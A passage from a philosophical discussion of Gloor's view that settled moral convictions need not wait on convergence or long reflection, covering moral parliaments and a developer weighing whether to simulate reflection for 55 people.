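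The loss is real because, on Gloor's view, a morality everyone converged on would appeal to each person for features she thought worth organising her life around, and someone with a settled conviction already has this. Convergence would add only that other people felt the same way. He compares someone with such a conviction to a marathon runner who knows that a sprinter has an equally good claim to be fit. The runner needn't stop training until they agree on what fitness really is.

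Gloor also doubts that people can avoid relying on their convictions by reflecting first. Somebody planning a long reflection has to decide whether to reflect alone or with others, whether to enhance her own mind, and in what order to meet new ideas. She might also never develop the sense of urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause, if the outside world is paused while she reflects and nobody needs rescuing from poverty. If she trusts herself to make these decisions at the start, it is hard to see why she shouldn't also trust some of her convictions about what matters.

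He thinks refusing all reflection is unwise for nearly everyone, partly because intelligent and decent people in the past often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. We may also be mistaking the lower slopes of one huge mountain for separate hills. How much someone should reflect therefore depends on how likely she thinks this mistake is and how firmly she holds her present views.

Gloor applies similar reasoning to a parliament of moral views. If a person thinks several moralities are equally defensible and can't commit to any of them, giving each some seats would be an improvised way of coping with indecision, not an expression of uncertainty about a fact. He doesn't object to people doing this or leaving some of their values undefined, as long as they understand what they are doing.

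His reply gives the altruist a good reason not to read the novel, if she is confident in her altruism and has thought about the alternatives. It doesn't give the developer a similar reason to stop studying D and E. She has no conviction about them, so she would lose only time by studying them further, and she might as well bet that a better argument will turn up. But if she tries to settle the matter by simulating centuries of reflection for all 55 people and acting on the result, she puts their convictions at risk. Some may be undecided and glad of the chance to think for longer, while others may be as sure of their values as the altruist is, and the developer would need to ask them before making that bet.
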